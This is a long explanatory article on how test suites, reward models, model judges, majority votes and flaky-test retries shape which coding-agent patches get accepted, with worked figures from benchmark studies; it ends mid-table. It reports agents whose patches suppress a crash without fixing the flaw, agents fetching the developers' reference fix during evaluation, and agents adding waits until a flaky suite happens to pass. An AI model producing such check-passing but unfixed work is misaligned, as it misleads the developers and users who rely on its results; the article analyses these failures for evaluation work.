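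This is compatible with the result that weaker models have lower precision, because the two measures use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues write that weaker models have a higher probability of producing false positives, by which they mean that a larger share of the *passing* programs are wrong. Iyengar measures the false-pass rate, the share of *wrong* programs that pass, which was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o.

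Both can be true at once because a strong model writes so few wrong programs. The table uses Iyengar's two false-pass rates with made-up accuracies of 10% and 85%, and assumes correct programs always pass.

| Out of 2,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Correct | 200 | 1,700 |
| Wrong | 1,800 | 300 |
| Wrong but passing | 27 | 93 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
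| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

In general, if correct programs always pass, the odds that a passing program is correct are

$$\frac{p}{f(1-p)}$$

so precision improves as long as the odds of a correct program, $p/(1-p)$, grow faster than the false-pass rate $f$. In the table, those odds grow 51-fold while the false-pass rate grows about 21-fold.

Precision matters to a team that merges whatever passes, and a stronger model improves it. But if the team relies on the tests to catch the agent's mistakes, a stronger model leaves it less protected. In Iyengar's figures, the HumanEval tests catch more than 98% of Vicuna's wrong programs but only 69% of GPT-4o's, probably because GPT-4o's remaining mistakes involve unusual inputs that the tests also miss. The strong model in the table also produces more than three times as many false passes in total, because it passes so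 much more often.

### Security patches that stop the crash

Newer evidence comes from tests of current agents on security bugs in real repositories. Many security repair benchmarks give each bug a *proof of concept*, an input that makes the faulty program crash, and accept a patch if the program no longer crashes on that input, which amounts to a test suite with one test. According to *PatchBench* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in one such benchmark, SEC-bench, on a budget of at most $5 per task. *PatchBench* does not treat this score as proof of skill at repair, because a patch can suppress one crash without fixing the bug, and the agent may have memorized the public fix.

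Researchers at Northwestern University measured how often the crash test is misleading. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) uses 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects, 62 of them in Go, 25 in Rust and the rest in C or C++. For each bug, the team had a crash input and the tests that the project's developers added when they fixed it. The researchers took some of the crash inputs from public reports and wrote others themselves, including 37 of the 62 for Go.

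Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reports results for three generations of Claude models. The newest, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the tests the maintainers wrote for the real fix only about 61% of the time, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. A bug in PHP, the web programming language, shows how this happens. One patch corrects the faulty logic as the maintainers did. Another raises an error whenever the inputs look unusual, which also stops the crash but breaks calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both pass PHP's existing tests, and only the maintainers' new test distinguishes them. The researchers call a patch that hides the crash and leaves the flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because users then believe the problem is gone.

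The study compares two checks on the same patches and doesn't rerun the agent until a patch passes, but it gives a rough starting estimate of how reliable the crash test would be for that. If the maintainers' tests are right, about 68% of this model's patches that pass the crash test are correct. The share would probably be lower for passing patches from reruns on the remaining tenth of the bugs, since those are presumably harder.

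The maintainers' tests aren't always right, though. One agent's correct fix was recorded as a failure because the test it added clashed with the maintainers' test file. A hidden background check in Claude Code also made commands stall, which looked like the model struggling. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success on the C and C++ bugs by 20 points. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that the tests developers ship with a fix often check more than whether the bug is gone. They can also encode where its root cause lies or which repair strategy is best, so a patch that removes the flaw in another way could fail. The true share of correct patches from Opus 4.7 is therefore probably between 61% and 90%, though a maintainer might not merge all of them. Help Net Security's summary doesn't say how many of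 the failures a person would call correct.

### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, once the standard benchmark for coding agents. Each of its 500 tasks pairs a real issue with the tests from the developers' fix, and the agent never sees those tests. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

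In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required an implementation detail that a correct solution need not have. In one such task, the agent has to fix a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignores declared types. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name. The name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

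In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task's description mentions only a missing root in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, but the developers fixed two other issues in the same change. Models often fixed the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers looked at each flagged task separately and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn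 its recommendation.

Neither audit shows that tests reject good work more often than they accept bad work. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it had little chance of finding tests that are too easy to pass. The audit of SWE-bench Pro did look for these. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. It's a little worrying that the agents noticed this fault less often, because it's the one that matters most when a team selects with tests.

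### Whether strict tests favour the reference solution

When a harness uses such tests to select patches, their effect depends on whether they reject wrong patches as often as correct ones. In the date function example, 20% of the patches are correct, all of those pass, and one wrong patch in ten passes too. Suppose the tests also import a function by a name that only one patch in ten uses. If correct and wrong patches use the name equally often, both pass rates fall to a tenth of their earlier values. The share of passing patches that are correct stays at 71%, but the harness needs 36 attempts on average to get a pass, up from 3.6. With a limit of ten attempts, it delivers a correct patch 18% of the time, down from 69%.

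The surviving patches all share the name, though most of the correct candidates did not. In this narrow sense, a strict test always favours candidates that resemble the reference solution, the developers' own fix. With many attempts, a candidate can resemble it by luck alone. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least one such solution failed, in some cases because the problem allows several right answers and the tests accept only one. They describe repeated sampling on these problems as partly a matter of trying until a correct program happens to give the expected output.

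OpenAI concludes that models which saw the problems in training are more likely to pass the underspecified tests. It reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. One of them requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies for memorized content, over as many as 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

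The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is not experimental. A controlled experiment would compare two versions of one model, only one of which had trained on the fixes, and check whether that version's advantage was larger on tasks with strict tests. OpenAI reports no such comparison. A model can also match a hidden requirement without having trained on the fix, for example by following the naming conventions in the surrounding code.

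The figures for SWE-bench Pro suggest that agents match hidden requirements fairly often. According to OpenAI, the best models pass 80.3% of the 731 public tasks, or about 587. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so a model with that score must pass at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could account for about 69 of those, leaving at least 36 tasks that the model passed even though the tests were too strict or the prompt was incomplete or misleading. The same calculation with the AI agents' lower counts gives at least 26. These figures don't show how many of the passes came from memory.

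In the Northwestern study, agents looked up the reference solution, so they didn't have to remember it. Help Net Security reports that one agent with web access fetched the developers' fix within its first four tool calls. Another, which had the project's full history, found an earlier related fix and copied it almost line for line. The researchers consider searching the history reasonable, since a human developer would do the same. But the resulting score is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

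Favouring the reference is sometimes reasonable. In the PHP example, the test written for the maintainers' fix is also the one that catches the bad patch, and a project may have good reasons to want a particular design. The problem is hiding that requirement from the agent. In ordinary development, an agent can usually open the tests and learn that the function must be called `get_annotation`. It can also see exactly which inputs the tests cover.

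## Picking the highest score from a model judge or reward model

When several patches pass the tests, or a task has no tests, the harness can keep the candidate that a reward model or model judge scores highest. With enough attempts, candidates with middling scores almost never win, so the limit is set by precision among the highest-scoring candidates rather than average precision across everything that passes.

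### Precision at the top of the scale

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 patches to the date function, of which 200 are correct.

| Score | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Share correct |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 720 | 3% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 165 | 45 | 79% |
| Above 0.9 | 15 | 35 | 30% |

Perhaps the reward model gives its highest scores to patches with long, confident comments, and most of those patches are wrong. If the harness accepts every patch that scores at least 0.5, it accepts 260 patches, of which 180 (69%) are correct.

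If the harness keeps the best of $n$ instead, the result depends on the band the winner comes from. Let $R_b$ be the share of patches in band $b$ or below, and $q_b$ the share of patches in band $b$ that are correct. Treating patches in the same band as tied, Iyengar shows that the winner is correct with probability

$$\sum_b \left(R_b^{\,n} - R_{b-1}^{\,n}\right) q_b$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the highest of $n$ scores falls in band $b$. In the example, the winner is correct 20% of the time with one candidate, 51% with five and 55% with ten, but only 34% with fifty. As $n$ grows, this approaches 30%, the precision of the top band. If 95% of the patches in the top band were correct, the limit would be 95%, much better than accepting any patch that scores above 0.5.

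The usual accuracy figure for a scorer doesn't reveal which of these will happen. That figure, the AUC, is the probability that a random correct patch outscores a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.88 in the example, which looks respectable. A formula from Dorner and colleagues shows that going from one candidate to two raises accuracy by

$$p(1-p)(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$$

or 12 points here. So the AUC settles how much the second candidate helps, but it says very little about the fiftieth.

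Dorner and colleagues prove that, when every candidate is either right or wrong, extra candidates can lower accuracy only if a higher score sometimes means a lower probability of being correct, as it does in the table. If that never happens, rerunning the agent until a candidate clears a high score threshold is slightly better than best-of-n. It is at least as accurate for the same average number of candidates, although both procedures approach the same limit in accuracy. The same pattern appeared on two sets of maths problems, with small Qwen3 models writing the answers and larger ones scoring them. However, the number of attempts a task will take is not known in advance, and the attempts are harder to run in parallel.

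### When a score is quality plus error

Patches also differ in degree, for example in how readable they are. The simplest model of a score for such a quality is

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{error}$$

where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the winning score averages $1.77 \times 1.41 = 2.50$. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of any given score on average. The winner's expected quality is therefore 1.25.

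Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal quality and error. When both have mean zero, it is

$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}=s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality with an error-free scorer |
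| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winning score is twice the winner's expected quality at every $n$, so anyone who treats the score as a measurement of quality will overestimate it. Expected quality still rises with $n$, so this kind of error never makes extra candidates harmful. But it takes 100 candidates with the noisy scorer to match 16 with a perfect one.

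Rare, very large errors are worse. Suppose a bug in the scorer adds 10 points to one candidate in 1,000 on average, regardless of quality. With 16 candidates, the bug seldom appears, and the winner's expected quality drops only from 1.25 to 1.23. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets the bonus, and a candidate with the bonus almost always wins. The winner's expected quality then drops from 2.29 to about 0.97, lower than the 1.23 expected with 16 candidates.

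Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result about such errors. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. An extremely high score then usually comes from one enormous error on a candidate of ordinary quality. If the error $X$ is independent of the quality $V$, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of $V$, then under mild conditions

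$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid V+X \ge t] = E[V]$$

In the limit, a candidate chosen for its high score is no better on average than one picked at random. The theorem is about candidates that score above a threshold $t$, but it also applies to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random candidate from those that would score above it, so the runner-up's score acts as the threshold, and it grows without limit as $n$ grows. If the error has very thin tails instead, as a normal error does, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality also grows without limit.

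To see which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. This is somewhat reassuring, but the theorems about high scores also assume that the error is independent of quality, and they say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. For example, if a scorer overrates long answers, its error depends on length, which can also affect quality.

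### How far best-of-n moves the output

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how far it moves the distribution of kept outputs away from what the model ordinarily writes. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the log of how many times more likely each output has become and averages this over the kept outputs. The standard expression for best-of-n is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

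with natural logarithms. To derive it, give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that score lower. Ordinary outputs have uniformly distributed ranks, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over the winners, and since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for a winner, this gives the expression above. It equals 1.84 for 16 candidates and 5.91 for 1,000, so over 60 times as many candidates moves the output only about three times as far by this measure.

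The expression is exact if no output occurs twice and no two scores tie. For a language model, which chooses from a finite set of texts, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression is an upper bound. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so it should be close for long programs, which rarely repeat word for word. It can be far off for short outputs. With only two possible outputs, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however many candidates the harness draws.

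Ties limit selection with a pass/fail check in the same way. If a share $s$ of candidates passes, choosing at random among the passes can't move the distribution further than $\log(1/s)$. In the earlier example, 28% of the patches to the date function pass, so the maximum is 1.27. Selecting on a fine-grained score can move the distribution much further, toward outputs that the model almost never produces and that may be absent from the scorer's training data.

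### Experiments on over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues measured how picking answers by their reward model score affects true quality. Human grading on the necessary scale was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for true quality. They had this "gold" model choose between pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Then they drew $n$ answers from a GPT-3 model, kept the one that the smaller reward model scored highest, and scored that answer with the gold model.

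As $n$ grew, the gold score first rose and later fell, a pattern called *over-optimisation*. The curve fitted

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. The researchers chose this form using results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested its predictions on a run up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more training data both gave better gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance.

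Independent normal error only slows the gain, so it can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

The formula also implies that the gold score falls slowly after its peak. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, a curve that peaks at 100 candidates would lose the whole gain only at about 5 million, if the formula held that far. For a team that picks the best of ten or twenty patches, a poor scorer is probably a bigger risk than this kind of over-optimisation. However, the evidence comes from old models, and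 a gold model built much like the models it tests may share some of their mistakes.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a version of the experiment that varied the amount of training data. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 choices made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they used the reward models to select from $n$ answers, with $n$ up to 8,192, and they recorded the highest average gold score across all values of $n$. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data. For the smallest reward model, growth with $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse.

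Their theory gives an upper bound on the gain in true reward from any method of selection:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence and $\rho$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Drawing more candidates raises $K$, but the bound stops rising once $K$ exceeds the term with $M$. After that, collecting more data raises the bound only slowly. Even if every response is relevant ($\rho = 1$), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by about 37%. The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, and the experiment again uses a model in place of people.

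### Votes among candidates and among judges

For tasks with a short final answer, a harness can pick the most common answer instead of using a scorer. Iyengar tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 128 competition problems mentioned earlier, from the MATH collection. With enough attempts, at least one answer was correct on 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only about 43%. More attempts don't close this gap. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, a larger sample makes it more certain that the wrong answer will be more common than the right one.

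Similarly, a majority vote among judges helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge accepts 30% of wrong answers. If nine judges make independent mistakes, a majority of them accepts only 10% of wrong answers. But if the same 30% of wrong answers fools every judge, the majority still accepts 30%.

Let $T_k$ be the probability that a majority of $k$ calls accepts a correct answer, and $F_k$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. With many candidates and a random choice among those accepted, Iyengar shows that $k$ calls give lower precision than one call exactly when

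$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Voting lowers precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, if it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of correct ones. Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of candidates are correct. Every judge call accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the other 10%, so voting doesn't change how many are accepted. Each call accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.75 if it is plausible, as 60% of them are, and 0.05 otherwise. A single call accepts 47% of the wrong answers. A majority vote over many calls accepts nearly all of the plausible ones, or about 60% of all wrong answers, and precision falls from 56% to 50%.

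Iyengar tested repeated judging on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, using published verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each judge call was simulated by drawing a verdict from one of the eight at random. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase. The eight extra calls barely changed the share of problems that ended in a correct answer, which moved by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

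The same judges were much more useful as a group on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With votes from nine calls, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Votes help more when there are many candidates because more wrong answers could then be accepted. The benefit of adding judges depends on how often they are wrong about the same answers, so the number of judges alone is a poor guide to how reliable their verdict is.

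### Search guided by a scorer

A scorer can also choose among unfinished candidates. In *beam search*, the model writes several possible first steps of a solution, the scorer ranks them, and the model continues only the few highest-ranked ones. This repeats at each step until the solutions are complete. The aim is to spend less computation on bad starts and more on promising ones.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifier-guided search with plain repeated sampling. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and two kinds of trained scorer. One estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, and the other judges whether each step is correct. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one complete solution was right.

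Search clearly beat repeated sampling when each produced one complete solution per problem. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, search with the step-checking scorer led by more than 20 percentage points. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, search with the scorer that predicts the final answer lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

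Most of the loss came from discarding partial solutions that could still have led to the right answer. The researchers checked for these by completing each partial solution several times. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, there was a step at which the scorer rejected every partial solution that could still have succeeded. Repeated sampling can't fail this way, because it finishes every solution it starts.

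Search did worst on the hard problems it was supposed to help with. For DeepSeekMath with the answer-predicting scorer, the deficit at 32 solutions was 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and 24 on the hardest. The deficit on the hardest level grew to 33 points when the training data contained only easier problems.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because beam search writes and scores many partial solutions for each one it completes, so counting only completed solutions understates its work. But the figures measure coverage, so a user would still have to pick out the correct solution. A scorer that discards good partial solutions may also be unreliable on finished ones. Still, sampling keeps any correct solution it produces, so a better check could find it.

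### Where scorers choose well

Some scorers do pick well from finished candidates. One is Weaver, a published method that combines many imperfect scorers into one score. When Iyengar kept the answer with the highest Weaver score from 4 to 64 candidates on MATH-500, 86% to 93% of the chosen answers were correct. When judges instead accepted or rejected each answer, about 81% of the accepted answers were correct.

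Picking the highest score also worked for software. Iyengar used 22 runs of an open coding agent on each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. A language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct, without running the patch. With two or more candidates, keeping the patch with the highest estimate resolved more issues than any of the fixed acceptance thresholds tried, probably partly because ranking always selects a patch, while a threshold can reject them all.

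Ranking also avoids one problem with fixed thresholds. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's answers, right and wrong, had mostly received higher scores. Raising all of one model's scores by a similar amount doesn't change which of its candidates ranks first, though it could matter if a harness ranks candidates from several models together.

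A scorer's accuracy over a whole benchmark can overstate how well it ranks candidates for the same task. On the SWE-bench issues, the AUC was 0.79 across all patches but 0.75 among patches for the same issue. Part of the higher figure came from the scorer giving higher scores to patches for easy issues, which doesn't help choose between patches for the same issue.

A selection method that works on one kind of task may not work on another. On GPQA, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave a correct answer only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for accepting answers on a single judge call.

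## Rerunning an unstable check until it passes

A model judge can return different verdicts on the same answer, and some tests are just as unstable on the same code, so a harness can also get a pass by repeating the check. In rerun-until-pass, each attempt produces a new patch, which has a fresh chance of being correct. Rerunning only the tests leaves the patch unchanged. If the test suite is stable, the result can't change either, but if it is unstable, a patch that fails 95% of the time has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 runs.

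### Why the same code passes and fails

A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the code. The date function's test could easily become flaky if another test switches the program to American dates and doesn't switch it back. When that other test runs first, `03/04/2026` comes out as 4 March and a correct patch fails. The causes here are shared state (a setting that both tests use) and the order of the tests. Other common causes are timing, as when a test waits one second for a result that sometimes takes two, and the network, as when a test needs a server that is briefly down.

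According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), Luo and colleagues examined 201 code changes that probably fixed flaky tests in 51 open-source projects. The main causes of flakiness were waits for background work, parts of a program running at the same time, and dependence on test order.

Agents may be adding to the problem by writing unstable tests. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a program that scans test code for risky patterns flagged agent-written tests about 1.4 times as often as human-written ones. Random values and file access were among the main reasons. A flagged test looks risky but may never have flaked.

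The product code can be unstable too. In a *race condition*, two parts of a program run at once and the result depends on which finishes first. Users may then run into the same failure, so ignoring the test means ignoring a bug in the product, as Google warns on its testing blog.

### What a retry rule lets through

Suppose a patch contains a race condition that makes a test fail in 30% of runs, so a single run rejects the patch 30% of the time. If the harness allows three independent runs and accepts any pass, it rejects the patch only when all three fail, which happens $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the time. In general, if a test fails in a share $q$ of runs and the harness accepts any pass among $r$ independent runs, it rejects the patch with probability $q^r$.

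Large organisations use rules of this kind. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that a test marked as flaky at Google is reported as failing only after it fails three times in a row. The test system for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, reruns a failed test up to five times, and any pass stops the test from blocking the build. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) describes the same approach for a large commercial database.

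The table gives the probability that each rule rejects a patch, depending on how often the test fails.

| Test fails in | One run | Three failures in a row (Google) | Six failures in a row (Chromium) | Majority of 11 runs | Any failure in three runs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1.5% of runs | 1.5% | 0.0003% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 4.4% |
| 30% of runs | 30% | 2.7% | 0.07% | 7.8% | 66% |
| 90% of runs | 90% | 73% | 53% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |
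| Every run | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Rerunning a check until it passes never hides a fault that shows in every run, but it lets most intermittent faults through. A majority vote across runs catches a fault that shows in 90% of runs but misses most faults that show in 30%. Rejecting a patch if any run fails catches far more faults, but also rejects more good patches.

### When a retry is reasonable

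A strict rule is often impractical. Micco writes that the average Google project has about 1,000 tests, all of which must pass before a release. If each test fails 1.5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the code, about 15 tests fail on each attempt, and all 1,000 pass about once in 3.7 million attempts. If a test has to fail three times in a row to count, all 1,000 pass 99.7% of the time. (This assumes independent failures, and reruns during the same network outage will probably fail together.)

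So retries are reasonable when the instability comes from the test environment. But a failure followed by a pass looks the same whether the environment or the patch caused the failure. Suppose 5% of an agent's patches contain the race condition above, and the environment makes the suite fail in 1.5% of runs on the other patches. Among patches that fail once and then pass, 43% contain the race condition. A reviewer who sees only the final pass would still put the probability at about 5%, so the harness should keep a record of the failed run.

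The error message can help tell the cases apart. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, the harness retried an operation only if the error matched a known infrastructure fault, such as a lost connection to the service that runs the code. It retried in all 102 runs where the researchers caused a temporary fault of this sort, and in none where they damaged the test environment itself.

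It also helps to run the failing test on the code from before the patch. If the old code passes ten times in a row, the test probably doesn't fail on it 30% of the time, since a test with that failure rate would pass ten straight runs only 2.8% of the time. Rare failures take far more runs to detect. A test that fails in 0.5% of runs needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure. If the test does fail on the old code, the patch probably didn't cause the failure, but the product may still have a race condition that somebody should fix.

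### How common flaky tests and hidden faults are

In 2016, about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result, and almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. In another count, Google found that about 63,000 of its 4.2 million tests, or 1.5%, had a flaky run within a week. That share is presumably lower than 16% partly because many flaky tests don't fail every week.

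It is much less clear how many real faults retries hide. Google (2016) said, in reply to a reader's comment on Micco's post, that it kept no accurate count of how often flaky tests mask bugs. But Micco reports that developers sometimes dismiss a failure as flaky and later realise their code caused it.

*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) covers 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds from nine months of 2022. Tests that passed on a rerun produced 1.83 million failures, while tests that failed every time produced 17,171, less than 1% of the total. But many flaky tests also caught faults. Of the 2,343 tests that failed persistently in at least one build, 38% flaked in other builds. In 1,766 of the 2,415 failing builds, only these flaky tests signalled the fault, so a team that ignored every test with a history of flaking would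 have missed it.

Haben and colleagues can't say how many faults the retries hid, because their study takes its labels from Chromium's retry rule. It labels a failure caused by a race condition as flaky if the test passes on any rerun.

A practitioner's article on tianpan.co, *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans*, reports that the software company Kong set agents to work on its 15 flakiest tests. Two turned out to reflect real bugs, one of them a race condition in authentication code. This is a second-hand account of a few unusually bad tests, so it doesn't show how often flaky tests reflect real bugs in general.

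Benchmarks for coding agents also have flaky tests. Brown and colleagues found them in 34 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite (11.3%). On 30 of the 34, even the developers' fix sometimes failed. In two other cases, the candidate patch caused the inconsistent results. The task involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The developers' fix sorted the items, but some of the model's patches did not, so they passed only when the items happened to come out in the right order. Accepting any pass would have allowed many chances for a lucky one, with up to 250 patches per problem, so the researchers ran each flaky suite 11 times per patch and took the majority result. The trend was much the same when they removed the flaky problems altogether.

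### What an agent does with a random failure

A developer who knows that a test often fails on Mondays will probably rerun it, but an agent usually doesn't know the test's history. tianpan.co describes agents that change correct code, abandon a good patch, or add waits and retries until the suite happens to pass. The article is a practitioner's report and doesn't measure how often this happens.

An agent could plausibly mistake a random pass for a fix. If a test fails at random in 30% of runs, it will pass after 70% of edits, even if they only change a comment. An agent that adds a two-second wait and then sees a pass can easily conclude that the wait fixed the problem. Even if the wait makes failures rarer, it may only be hiding a race condition.

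Small failure rates also add up across a suite. With 1,000 tests that each fail at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch fails the suite 63% of the time. The agent would see an average of 1.7 failed runs before a pass, and each could lead it to edit a patch that was already correct.

Published experiments address this question only indirectly. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), commercial coding agents changed code after running it in 49.2% of cases (67.5% for Claude Code and 31.0% for Codex), but these figures don't separate random failures from real ones. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) shows that agents also rerun tests without changing the patch. Depending on the set-up, between 23 and 107 tasks had at least six redundant reruns. Some agents didn't know how to run the project's tests, and others kept repeating a test whose result was already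 clear. Repeating a flaky test in this way could produce a pass by chance, without anyone intending it.

*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a Google agent that suggests repairs when a developer's change fails tests. Before the agent starts, a filter skips known flaky tests and tests that already fail without the change. The filter can only skip flaky tests if someone maintains a record of them.

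### Reporting success over several attempts

Agents are unstable too, so an agent's reported success rate depends on how repeated attempts are counted. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$.

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 16.8% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Pass@5 is relevant to a user who can reliably recognise a correct attempt, while pass^5 suits someone who needs the agent to get the same kind of task right every time.

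Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so researchers estimate both figures task by task. If an agent makes $m$ attempts at a task and $c$ succeed, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

These are the shares of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain at least one success and only successes, respectively. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

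In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) applied the formulas to 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The table compares two of their results with what the simple formulas would give if every task were equally hard.

| Agent | One attempt | pass@5, measured | pass@5, equal tasks | pass^5, measured | pass^5, equal tasks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
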